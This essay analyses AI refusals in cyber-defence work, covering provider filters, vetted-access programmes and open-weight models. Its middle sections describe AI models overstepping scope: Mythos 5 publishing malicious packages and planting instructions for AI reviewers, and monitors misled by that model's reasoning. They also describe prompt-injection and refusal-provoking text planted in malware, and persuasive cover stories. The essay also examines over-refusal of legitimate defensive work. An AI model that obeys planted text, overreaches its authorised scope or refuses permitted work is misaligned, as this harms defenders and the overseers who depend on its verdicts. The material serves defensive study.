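Linder and colleagues, most of whom worked at the AI security company Irregular, start from the premise that a model cannot reliably infer a user's intent from a request. They cite the GTG-1002 attack, in which the attackers disguised their purpose and split the work into requests that each looked harmless.

Knowing which account sent a request is of limited help, because anyone with a stolen access key can send requests that appear to come from the legitimate customer. In October 2026, *OpenCode Breach Could Affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google* (Poireault, 2026) reported a breach at OpenCode, whose software lets people use coding agents with models from different providers. The breach may have exposed customers' access keys for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models.

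Under this much uncertainty, refusing can be right even when the person asking is honest, just as a pharmacist can be right to turn away a real patient who has lost the prescription. Whether it is right depends on the stakes. Linder and colleagues propose that developers disregard a request's stated purpose and rate it by how much of an attack it would carry out, how much harm that attack could do, how much expertise the answer supplies, how much it would help a defender, and how often legitimate users ask for such a thing.

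Under this approach, there is a strong case for refusing to write a new exploit but a weak one for refusing to help Hugging Face investigate an attack. Explaining an attack that has already happened doesn't carry out any part of it, and the attackers already know what their own code does. Legitimate users presumably make such requests far more often than criminals do. A criminal could submit somebody else's malware to learn from it, but that harm seems unlikely to be 19 times the benefit to a company trying to find out which of its passwords an intruder has stolen.

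This also shows a limit of the 1,000-request example, which assumes that all the requests are identical. A responder who wants an old attack decoded is asking for something different from an attacker who wants a new one written, even if both paste in the same code. A rule based on what the user wants done with the code can separate many such requests, even when the user's identity is unknown.

#### The case against the filter

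The remaining possibility is that a provider's filter, rather than the model, blocked the request, in which case changing the model's training would not help. All the blocks in *MobileCybench* were of this kind and came with the same error message. Such filters can be blunt. In Anthropic's tests on the July incidents, its cyber classifiers reacted to the opening instructions of a hacking exercise before the model had taken any action.

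Hugging Face says the providers' guardrails blocked its requests, which suggests a filter. Its later statement that the models "refused" a large part of the work could describe either a filter or the models' own training, which are easy to confuse from the outside. GLM-5.2, which replaced those models, offers some evidence for a filter, because it ran on Hugging Face's own machines without a provider's filter. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that the responders altered it to remove its refusals, and the earlier GLM-5 held back part of its answer to 12 of the 50 ambiguous questions in Yang and colleagues' test. But GLM-5.2 may also have had weaker safety training than the Claude models, so the comparison can't isolate the filter's effect.

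On balance, a faulty filter is the most likely explanation of what happened to Hugging Face. The provider is still responsible, because it chose how sensitive to make the filter and presumably knew that it would stop some honest customers. A filter that blocks most of what resembles an attack will work worst during a real incident, when nearly everything a responder has to submit resembles one. An attacker could exploit this by writing malware designed to provoke refusals.

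## Can the evidence itself mislead the AI that examines it?

Since at least June 2025, attackers have been putting text in malware for AI models to read. Experiments show that such text can mislead some models, but there is little public evidence that it has worked in a real attack. One model can also mislead another unintentionally, as Anthropic found when it ran a monitor on the record of Mythos 5's attack.

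A computer running a script skips the comments, which are notes for human readers, but a model examining the script reads both the comments and the code. ESET, a security company, points out that today's models process trusted instructions and untrusted material without reliably separating them.

Suppose a bank's responder finds a script on a hacked server and asks a model whether it is dangerous. The attacker may have added text that orders the model to call the script harmless, which is prompt injection. The text may instead mention something so alarming that the model or its provider's filter refuses to continue. Or it may give an innocent explanation of what the script does, which the model accepts as evidence. (Some security companies call all of these prompt injection.)

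If the model refuses, the responder at least knows that it gave no answer, unless the scanning software treats a missing answer as a clean result. If the model follows the order or accepts the explanation, the responder gets a wrong answer. The error may be hardest to catch when the model accepts the explanation, because the answer then comes with plausible reasons.

### Orders hidden in malware

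Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes an early case, a malware prototype that its author named Skynet. Somebody anonymously uploaded it in early June 2025 to VirusTotal, a site that checks suspicious files. The prototype contained a message telling any AI model to drop its instructions and report finding no malware. The researchers gave the code to OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1, and both models ignored the message. The program looked half-finished, and the researchers could only guess at the author's motive.

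By June 2026, similar messages had appeared in working malware. In the Hades campaign, attackers put malicious code into Python packages, many of them for computational biology. StepSecurity found instructions in the malicious file for AI models to ignore the code and certify the package as clean. The company warns that poorly designed scanners could follow these instructions, but does not report a case in which one did.

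Hades also planted instructions in the configuration files of AI coding tools, so that opening an infected project with one of these tools could restart the malware. For a responder, that would be worse than a wrong verdict. Planted instructions can do more damage when the agent has more access.

Another approach is to make the model think its tools are failing. SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* examines a piece of malware for Apple computers. The researchers link the malware, with high confidence, to activity aligned with North Korea. It contains 38 fake system messages about problems such as a full disk or an expired login. SentinelLABS thinks the aim is to make an AI analyst abandon or refuse the analysis, but does not report whether this works.

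Plain orders planted in the evidence seem to be a weak way to mislead leading models. In *ALIBI*, Choi, Jung and colleagues (2026) added such orders to 35 malicious programs that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had correctly identified. Gemini did not call any of the altered programs harmless.

### A fake request about nuclear weapons

In August 2026, ESET reported that a malicious script used against a target in Ukraine contained a comment asking for help with building a nuclear weapon. The script downloaded and installed more malware, and the comment had no effect on how it ran. ESET, which named the technique GuardBreaker, believes the attackers wanted an AI scanner to refuse the request and stop before it reached the malicious code.

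ESET attributes the script to UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned group. According to *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware* (Markovic, 2026), the group typically targets transport and energy organisations. It has also passed targets on to Sandworm, a hacking group linked to Russian military intelligence.

The trick is not known to have worked. ESET infers from the comment that the attackers expected an AI scanner, but it does not say that the target used one, and it does not name any model that refused to read the script.

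The Hades attackers had already tried something similar in June, with a request about biological and nuclear weapons. Tom's Hardware's *New malware campaign tricks AI scanners with fake nuclear weapon prompts* reports that a user of X gave the file to Anthropic's Fable, which paused the chat. The article calls this test unscientific. It shows that a file can provoke a refusal in an ordinary chat, but a company's scanner may work quite differently.

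A small experiment in *Acoda* (2026), a paper about protecting code from AI analysis, also produced refusals. The researchers added alarming text to ten code samples and gave each sample to two small open-weight models three times. Each model sometimes refused, but in fewer than half of its 30 attempts. The added text also included an instruction not to analyse the code, so some of these refusals may have been the models following that instruction.

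JFrog's *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away* explains that this trick is unusual because the attacker wants the model to refuse, which is supposed to be the safe outcome. The attack succeeds if the model stops reading the file, even if the model doesn't trust it.

Whether a refusal helps the attacker depends on how the scanning software handles it. If the software lets through any file that doesn't trigger a warning, the malware gets in. If the software sends refused files to a person, the attacker has drawn attention to the malware, since hardly any legitimate scripts contain a request for a nuclear weapon.

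### An innocent explanation

Choi and colleagues also tested whether a cover story could lead a model to classify malware as legitimate software. They added the story to the same 35 Windows programs without changing what the programs did. The table shows the verdicts on the altered programs.

| Model | Harmless | Suspicious or undecided | Malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30 | 1 | 4 |
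| GPT-5.5 Pro | 0 | 25 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 | 15 | 20 |

Gemini rejected every direct order planted in the evidence but accepted the planted story in 30 of 35 cases. A model that resists planted instructions can still be easy to persuade, because it has to consider explanations seriously to judge evidence.

GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 never called a program harmless, though they often gave a milder verdict than "malicious". A milder verdict can still help an attacker, because busy analysts look at the most serious alerts first. But the table may exaggerate the effect on these two models. The researchers chose the 35 programs because Gemini had called the originals malicious, and the other models may have rated some of them only suspicious.

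The story worked less well on 40 malicious Linux programs, whose behaviour it explained less convincingly. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed its verdict to harmless for 16 of them. That model is well behind Google's current ones, so these rates may not apply to the scanners companies now use.

Crude reassurance can even backfire. Cloudflare's *Threat report* (2026) describes an experiment that tested false safety claims in short pieces of code. Too many such claims made detection more likely for most of the less advanced models. The company noted that this first experiment did not cover full-length scripts. The result is compatible with that of Choi and colleagues if models treat bare assurances as a warning sign but accept a story that explains the evidence.

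### A monitor misled by another model's reasoning

Misleading text can come from the monitored model's reasoning as well as from an outside attacker. Anthropic's offline monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's attack through PyPI, because it concluded from the model's reasoning that the setting was simulated.

The monitor uses Claude Opus 4.8 to look for sabotage and unusually reckless behaviour, and a second filter follows. Publishing malicious software is reckless on the real internet but may be acceptable in a simulated exercise. The monitor's verdict therefore depended largely on whether the setting was real. Mythos 5 repeatedly got this wrong in its reasoning, describing the results of 72% of its actions as part of a simulation.

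This can happen without any intent to deceive. Mythos 5 wrote its reasoning while working on a task, and the monitor treated that reasoning as information about the situation. A night guard makes the same kind of mistake by accepting a foreman's sincere but wrong claim that a building is empty and letting the demolition proceed without checking.

Anthropic could not determine whether Mythos 5's reasoning was sincere, but the monitor would have read the same words either way, so training a model not to lie would not fully solve the problem.

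In AISI's tests, the same model did try to influence AI reviewers by planting instructions for them in its code. A monitor has to cope with text that could mislead it, whether or not the model intended that.

Which model the monitor used may also have mattered. Anthropic put several models in Mythos 5's place partway through the attack and asked whether the systems involved were real. Opus 4.8 acknowledged that they were real in at most about 22% of its answers, while the newer Mythos 5.1 did so in about 65%. A monitor based on a newer model might therefore be harder to mislead, although answering a direct question is easier than noticing unprompted that the systems are real.

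GPT-5.6 Sol showed a similar weakness when it adopted the viewpoint of the agents whose Hugging Face transcripts it was reading.

### Why safety training both helps and hurts

Training can make planted orders less effective. Developers teach models that text returned by a tool has no authority of its own, and training a model to avoid harm should also make it less likely to certify malware as safe. Plain orders failed against o3, GPT-4.1 and Gemini, which fits this explanation, but the tests did not separate the effect of training from that of general ability.

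The same safety training teaches models to decline requests for help with weapons, and an attacker can trigger a refusal on purpose by planting such a request in a file. Ideally, a model would notice that the request came from the file and not from the responder, and would keep working without obeying it. But refusals often depend on what a text contains rather than on who wrote it, as Campbell and colleagues found with ordinary requests from defenders.

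Providers can't tell their filters to ignore the contents of files, because a person who wanted forbidden help could then put the request in a file and ask the model to answer it. A filter that screens files along with the user's messages prevents this, but it also lets a malware author block the analysis by putting forbidden text in the malware.

Training a model to refuse harmful requests does little against a cover story, because a model that accepts the story has no reason to refuse. Training it to question the story could help more. Choi and colleagues report that when Opus 4.7 kept its verdict of "malicious", its reasoning treated the cover story as suspicious, since legitimate software rarely contains text meant to convince analysts that it is harmless.

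### Which defences work?

SentinelLABS advises developers of analysis tools to treat everything in a malware sample as hostile input, never as instructions, and to be prepared to withhold some of it from the model. This should help most against planted instructions. It is less effective against persuasion, because text can still sway a model's conclusions even when the model identifies it as possibly written by an attacker.

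Choi and colleagues warned Gemini that an attacker controlled the text in each file and told it to verify any claims in that text about the file. In their test, the warning reduced the number of malicious programs that Gemini called harmless from 29 to 15 out of 35.

The researchers therefore recommend that ordinary software check the claims in a file before the model sees them. If a program is labelled as coming from a certain company, the software can check for that company's digital signature and pass the result to the model. The researchers did not test this defence, and it would not catch everything. StepSecurity reports that Hades could use a victim's own publishing system to release infected packages with valid records of origin.

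ESET advises that no single model should have sole authority to declare code safe, and that a missing answer should trigger further checks. This is the most direct remedy for provoked refusals and doesn't require a better model, but ESET gives no figures for how well it works. ESET also warns that attackers may force human reviews to gain time, so a company that adopts this rule needs enough reviewers to keep up.

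Older detection methods can provide some of those further checks. Schneier on Security's *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (2026) quotes an analysis of Hades which found that pattern matching and behavioural rules still worked, and that the planted text mainly threatened scanners that consult a language model first. Planted requests and excuses don't affect these older methods, but the methods can still miss malware. No static scanner on VirusTotal detected the Apple malware when SentinelLABS published its analysis.

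The same alteration can also weaken both kinds of check. Windows Defender, Microsoft's antivirus program, had detected 39 of the 50 Windows programs that Choi and colleagues started with, but it missed 10 of those 39 after the researchers added the cover story. The added material had changed file features that Defender uses to recognise malware, although Defender doesn't evaluate the story itself.

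Anthropic recommends testing whether biased reasoning can mislead monitors that read another model's chain of thought. It has added another offline monitor aimed at incidents like these. A developer could also run one monitor with the chain of thought and another without it. In Anthropic's tests, at least one of the two would have flagged each of its three main incidents. But the second monitor might raise many more false alarms, and Anthropic's assessment doesn't give its false-alarm rate.

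## Who should get a model that refuses less?

Security workers who can show who they are and what they have permission to test have a good claim to a model that refuses less. Vetting them helps prevent misuse, but the agents in the July incidents did harm without anyone misusing them. The case is strongest for responders who use a model to read and explain evidence. An agent that can act on live systems also needs containment, whoever runs it.

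### Programmes that vet the user

OpenAI began offering trusted access in February 2026. In *Trusted Access for Cyber*, it said the programme would reduce friction for defenders while preventing data theft, the creation or use of malware, and destructive or unauthorised testing. The programme has two tiers and now governs access to Daybreak, OpenAI's suite of security products. Anthropic runs a similar scheme with three tiers, according to its *Cyber Verification Program* page, updated on October 6, 2026.

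| Tier | Who can apply | Work it covers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Individuals, companies and governments | Incident response, malware analysis, code review, checking patches |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Organisations only | Advanced authorised security tests, controlled vulnerability research |
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities |
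| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised penetration testing, developing exploits and attack tools |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Authorised testing of critical systems such as power grids |

An individual who applies to Anthropic needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number. Applicants for Red Team Access need further evidence, such as professional certifications or public research. In-house teams must also confirm that somebody with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Anthropic reviews applications for Specialized Access together with the US government.

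These checks give the provider information it can't reliably get from a prompt. In the earlier example of 1,000 identical requests, 950 came from defenders and 50 from attackers, a ratio of 19 to 1. Suppose vetting approves 90% of the defenders and 10% of the attackers. The provider then serves 855 defenders and 5 attackers, or 171 to 1, so it can justify answering much riskier requests. If only half the defenders apply while every attacker does, the ratio falls to about 86 to 1 and the model still refuses more than half the defenders.

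An attacker can also steal an approved account. Anthropic therefore requires members to use multi-factor authentication and to replace their software access keys at least every seven days. From December 15, 2026, it will ban long-lived keys in Defense Access and require phishing-resistant sign-in. OpenAI's application form, *Request Daybreak Access*, says that its checks "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse".

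Approved users still face limits. In every tier, Anthropic prohibits mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage, extortion and election interference, along with any request that states a malicious purpose. OpenAI allows work only on systems the user owns or has explicit permission to test, and bans members from passing their access on to customers.

#### The newest models

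The two companies differ most in what they offer ordinary defenders. Anthropic includes Mythos 5.2, its strongest model for security work, in every tier, so even an independent researcher can apply to use it. OpenAI reduces refusals for Daybreak Blue users on models such as GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol, but not on GPT-6.2 Astra or GPT-6.2 Sol. Those require Daybreak Red, which individuals cannot currently apply for.

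OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra describes training the model so that it can refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high risk. Most customers therefore don't have to apply for a model that refuses less, but the company has to identify suspicious users correctly, and an incident responder who pastes in an intruder's commands may look suspicious.

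#### Applying before an incident

Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access in two days and Red Team Access in two weeks, though high demand is currently slowing Red Team Access decisions. Hugging Face finished its analysis in hours, so applying after it discovered the intrusion would have been too late. Security firms need separate approval to use the programme for customers, which takes about another week. A hospital that relies on an outside response firm should therefore find out whether the firm already has this approval.

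Responders may also hesitate to send evidence to a provider. Anthropic keeps data from its Mythos models for 30 days by default to monitor for misuse, and that data could include passwords an intruder stole. Organisations that are already exempt from data retention can generally stay exempt for internal work. Daybreak approval doesn't exempt an organisation from data retention.

### How vetted users fare

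The best published figures come from OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), which reports how often the company's models completed advanced requests in testing, such as developing an exploit chain or bypassing a login check.

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, usual safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
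| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Daybreak Blue removes the filters around GPT-5.6 Sol, but this barely changed its score. The model's own training therefore caused nearly all the remaining refusals, and OpenAI had to train a separate model to reduce them. At Hugging Face, by contrast, the obstacle was probably a provider's filter.

OpenAI tested Daybreak Blue on requests that were much closer to attacking than to investigating, so the low score doesn't mean the tier is unhelpful to responders. OpenAI gives no comparable figure for decoding malware or reconstructing a break-in, which is presumably the work most Blue users want help with.

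InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки* (2026) ("AI increasingly refuses to help with cybersecurity questions") reports industry complaints that, even after a user passes verification, the same request may get a detailed answer one day, a shortened one another day and a refusal on a third. Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security company NCC Group, says researchers can hardly confirm that a flaw is dangerous without trying to reproduce it. A refusal at that stage can leave a company unsure whether the flaw needs urgent repair.

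The article appeared in July, before either company introduced its present tiers, and it gives no count of how often this happened. The inconsistency could come from randomness in the models' answers, earlier messages in the conversation or a change to the provider's filters. Settings are now another possible cause, because Daybreak users in the Codex app get ordinary refusals unless they turn on a setting that is off by default.

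In August, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were still experiencing high refusal rates across leading models. Both companies warn that even approved users may find legitimate work blocked. But OpenAI quotes Jared Atkinson, chief technology officer of the security company SpecterOps, as saying that GPT-5.6-Cyber needed less than a day for work that earlier models had failed to finish over several weeks of on-and-off attempts. OpenAI selected that testimonial, so it shows that the programme can work well but not that it usually does.

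Campbell and colleagues propose that developers routinely measure how often their models refuse authorised work, how much those refusals harm the task, and whether the models respond sensibly to evidence that the user is authorised. Repeating the same requests from a verified account over several weeks would also directly test the complaint that models change their answers.

#### People who don't apply

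techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026) is an angry account by an engineer who asked Claude Code to look for easy security improvements in a product he was working on. It found a flaw that needed a one-line fix, and then a safeguard stopped the work. He objects to showing a passport, waiting several days and giving up privacy protections in order to defend his own service.

Part of his complaint about data doesn't apply to everyone, since organisations with an existing exemption can often keep it. But Anthropic says nobody needs the programme for everyday secure development, which seems to include a one-line fix to one's own product. If filters often block such work, it is better to correct the filters than to rely on the programme, because many developers will never apply.

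### Choosing the organisations

Anthropic took a more selective approach when it launched *Project Glasswing* (2026) in April. It gave Claude Mythos Preview to partners such as Microsoft, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It committed up to $100 million in usage credits. Anthropic wanted these organisations to find and repair flaws before attackers got models with similar abilities.

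In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. *Expanding Project Glasswing* explains that a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic, and that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. By this standard, a regional hospital would not qualify, but the company that writes its software might. The hospital would then benefit from safer software but get no help investigating a break-in of its own.

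Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out that selective access gives AI companies a new kind of power, because they help decide which defenders can use the most advanced tools. A security firm without access may lose customers to one that has it. In April, Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually be best placed to run large security projects like Glasswing, but in October it decided instead to move Glasswing's members into the Specialized Access tier of its own programme.

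#### Mythos and Fable

Anthropic also sells the same model in two forms. Claude Mythos 5, launched in June for vetted organisations, is the model underlying the publicly available Claude Fable 5, with the safeguards lifted in some areas. The November versions, Claude Mythos 5.2 and Claude Fable 5.2, have the same relationship.

The safeguards therefore matter more than which model they are on. On Anthropic's own hacking tasks, Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3%. Claude Opus 5.5, which anyone can buy with safeguards, scored 67.6% when tested without them, higher than the previously restricted Mythos 5.1, which scored 61.7%. A developer that restricts only its most advanced model may soon need similar protection for its ordinary products.

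#### Results without the model

A company can also share a model's findings with customers without letting them direct the model. In *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), Anthropic argues that direct access is the riskiest arrangement because a malicious user can try to steer the model. A customer who receives only a security alert or a suggested patch has much less opportunity to steer it.

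In Claude Security, an Anthropic product, a customer selects some of its own code, Mythos scans it, and the customer receives a list of flaws with severity ratings and suggested fixes. A person must approve every patch. This limits what a user with bad intentions or a model that might go too far can do, since the model doesn't install anything. The arrangement suits routine scanning better than a live investigation, in which a responder has to ask new questions as the evidence comes in.

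### Running the model oneself

A defender who runs an open-weight model doesn't need a provider's approval. Cisco Talos, the networking company's threat-research group, argues that security teams should have the final say over what their AI may do. It calls the time teams lose to refusals a "safety penalty". A provider can also disrupt a team's work by changing its rules or its model without warning. Talos wants to keep safeguards but have the organisation using the model control them.

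A security team can get that control most simply by running the model on its own hardware, but buying the hardware can take months, and few teams have specialists to run it. A team can also rent dedicated machines from a company that adds no refusals of its own. These machines are often scarce, and shared ones may come with the restrictions the team wanted to avoid.

A team could also keep using a hosted model and have software send anything it refuses to a smaller model that the team controls. This makes an answer more likely, but it also overrides every correct refusal. If a dishonest employee asked for help stealing payroll records, the software would pass the request to a model more likely to comply. Sending refused requests to a supervisor would be safer, though slower.

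Talos's most speculative proposal is for an industry to pay for a shared model. Hospitals, for instance, could fund one together and agree on its rules. But they would all need it at once during an attack on the whole sector.

Some defenders already divide their work between hosted and self-run models. Paolo Stagno of the security company Crowdfense told InternetUA that his colleagues mostly use hosted models to take programs apart and study them, but find flaws and develop exploits on their own machines. An unknown flaw can be worth millions of dollars, so they care about secrecy as well as refusals. Irei (2026) reports in *AIがサイバー攻撃調査を拒否？* ("Is AI refusing to investigate cyberattacks?") that security vendors are moving to products that can switch between several models or use open-weight ones.

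The main evidence for Talos's position is Hugging Face's blocked investigation, which Talos describes as a delay that most organisations would handle less well. Talos gives no figures for how much time security teams in general lose to refusals, and it advises them to start by measuring their own refusal rates. Hugging Face drew a more limited lesson from the incident. It told defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready on their own machines before an attack, and said its experience was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

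#### Who answers for a self-run model?

An organisation that downloads a model takes over jobs that a provider would otherwise do. AvePoint's *Are Open-Weight AI Models a Cybersecurity Threat?* lists patching and keeping the guardrails effective among these jobs. The organisation also has to notice when an agent goes wrong. OpenAI now monitors GPT-6 Astra for misaligned behaviour whenever outside customers use it with tools, but a company running GLM-5.2 on its own machines must build its own monitor or do without one.

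Customers are still responsible for how they use a hosted model. OpenAI tells Daybreak members that they must keep their use within the approved scope. But if a hosted agent damages a supplier's server, the provider may have records of what happened and can change the model for everyone. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a better version but can't make anyone install it.

A model that defenders run themselves is a good choice for examining copies of logs on an isolated machine, where a mistake would mostly affect the analysis. It is riskier as an agent with administrator access. The open-weight models in Gray Swan's tests cheated more often than the best hosted ones. A defender who chooses a model because it seldom refuses may learn little about the rest of its behavior.

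### Do refusals burden only defenders?

Campbell and colleagues argue that refusals burden defenders more than attackers, because attackers can choose models without safety training while most defenders work under company rules and use hosted models. Talos makes the stronger claim that "the adversary pays none of this penalty". Chris Thompson, who runs the security company RemoteThreat, told InternetUA that the restrictions push law-abiding specialists towards Chinese open-weight models such as GLM.

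There is good evidence for this argument's claim about defenders, including the refusals in the student competition and the blocks at Hugging Face. The claim about attackers is too strong. ReliaQuest found that many criminals have moved to weaker models to avoid these restrictions, so they do lose some capability.

Refusals probably hinder unskilled attackers the most. Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (2026) argues that people who spend years learning a dangerous skill usually absorb their profession's ethics along the way. Doctors know how to poison someone without leaving a trace, but murderous doctors are rare. An AI adviser can give the same ability to people who never joined the profession. The argument is plausible, but it rests on analogy and doesn't measure how many attacks refusals have prevented.

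In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, the security researcher Joshua Saxe (2026) argues against restricting either kind of model. He points out that defenders outnumber attackers, have more computing power and can check software before releasing it. He also thinks skilled attackers can already get into any organisation they want, so they gain less from AI than defenders do. He would make advanced hosted models widely available and rely on monitoring, detecting abuse and responding quickly.

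Saxe's point about skilled attackers partly supports Schneier's worry, though. If experts gain little from AI, most of the extra danger comes from people who couldn't have carried out an attack before, and refusals are most likely to stop those people. Saxe could reply that monitoring would deter them too, since he expects attackers to avoid hosted models whose providers watch and block them. But monitoring works poorly against someone who needs only one answer, because they keep a working exploit even after the provider closes their account.

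Who should get a model that refuses less depends largely on how far open-weight models trail hosted ones. Saxe puts the gap at a few months, and Talos says it has mostly closed for reasoning. The smaller the gap, the less attackers and defenders lose by switching to an open-weight model when a hosted one refuses. Defenders without the staff to run a model would still face the hosted models' refusals.

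Refusing to explain malware that an attacker has already used is harder to justify than refusing to write a new exploit. CTech argues that providers can't take a claim of authorisation at face value, but that completely ignoring the user and the setting favours attackers. Vetting users is reasonable for the riskier tasks, as long as ordinary investigation doesn't require it.

### What vetting leaves out

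A model that refuses less helps incident responders decode malware. But when a defender runs it as an agent, it can also have fewer safeguards if it goes wrong, and anyone who steals an approved account gets something close to a model that an attacker has altered to refuse less. Vetting users protects better against account theft than against an agent going wrong.

Mythos 5 is the clearest example of this difficulty. Anthropic offered it to vetted defenders, and it then went out of bounds more than any other model in both Anthropic's and AISI's comparisons. Fable 5 is the same underlying model, so it presumably had the same tendencies. The public's protection came partly from the safeguards around Fable, which included classifiers that would have blocked all three of Anthropic's main incidents.

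Those classifiers reacted to the opening description of a hacking exercise. Authorised testers give models much the same description, so a useful programme for testers has to let it through. But this removes a safeguard that would also have stopped the agent from attacking a stranger's systems. Even when the user is honest and has a signed contract, the agent can still act outside its terms.

Reducing a model's refusals doesn't necessarily make it reckless. In Betley and colleagues' experiments, models trained only to comply with harmful requests did not become broadly misaligned. Anthropic's current programme starts with Mythos 5.1, which overreached much less than Mythos 5 in both sets of tests. The method matters too, because switching off a filter leaves the model unchanged, whereas training it to refuse less, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6-Cyber, could change its other behaviour.

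OpenAI acknowledges that models with reduced safeguards carry extra risks from misalignment as well as misuse. In its August announcement, OpenAI said that GPT-5.6-Cyber had no part in the Hugging Face attack and that a system card would follow. The announcement covers the model's completion rates and hacking skills but not how often it acts outside its authorised scope, which a defender most needs to know before letting it act alone.

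The programmes' compulsory rules also apply more to the account than to the agent. In August, OpenAI required individual Daybreak members to use hardware security keys but only "strongly" encouraged members using Codex to turn on automatic review of the agent's actions. Anthropic requires controls on outbound network traffic for Red Team and Specialized Access but not for Defense Access, although all three include Mythos models. These controls could stop an agent from reaching a stranger's server even if it had decided the server was in scope.

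Neither company's tiers distinguish between asking a model questions and leaving an agent running overnight. A better arrangement would give verified responders a model that rarely refuses for examining evidence on an isolated machine, and would require network limits and live monitoring before the same model could act on production systems. Most responders would lose little, because the model could still explain malware to them. Those who wanted an agent to contain an attack would need to prepare more.

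### Should governments limit open-weight models?

Governments can restrict a hosted model and later reverse the decision. OODA Loop's *How AI guardrails are impeding the work of offensive cybersecurity researchers* reports that the US government imposed export controls on Mythos and Fable in June 2026, at least partly because of a report that people could bypass their guardrails. Anthropic made Mythos 5 unavailable for a time, and later announced that the government had lifted the controls on the model and that the company had restored access for a set of US organisations.

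A restriction on open-weight models would mainly affect future releases, because people keep the copies they have already downloaded. A US rule also could not easily stop a Chinese developer from publishing a model. Under such a rule, American defenders might have to choose between hosted models that refuse some of their work and open-weight models from abroad.

The public argument in the summer of 2026 was about restrictions the US might adopt. Saxe warned in July that American developers would take a serious risk by abandoning the market for advanced open-weight models. In early August, Nvidia and 36 partners launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, which argues that defenders need advanced AI they can inspect, modify and run themselves. ExtraHop's *Open Models Need Open Context* (2026) supports that argument and warns that blanket restrictions "would concentrate defensive capability in a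 handful of opaque systems". Nvidia sells chips for running such models, and ExtraHop sells network security, so both have a commercial interest in the outcome. Irei's report shows that vendors were still openly building on self-run models in October.

The case for some limit on open-weight models is that a release can't be undone. Saxe himself says attackers can make these models more useful to them than hosted ones by removing the safety training and training them further for attacks. The developer also can't vet the people who download the files or watch for abuse. Limiting the most capable models could therefore allow time to repair software, even if attackers eventually got those abilities.

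Developers could get some of that benefit without a ban by copying Glasswing's approach. They could give an open-weight model to maintainers of critical software several months before publishing it, and test how it behaves with its refusals removed. Defenders would still get a model they could run themselves, but the delay would help only if maintainers fixed the flaws the model found and their customers installed the fixes before the model was published.
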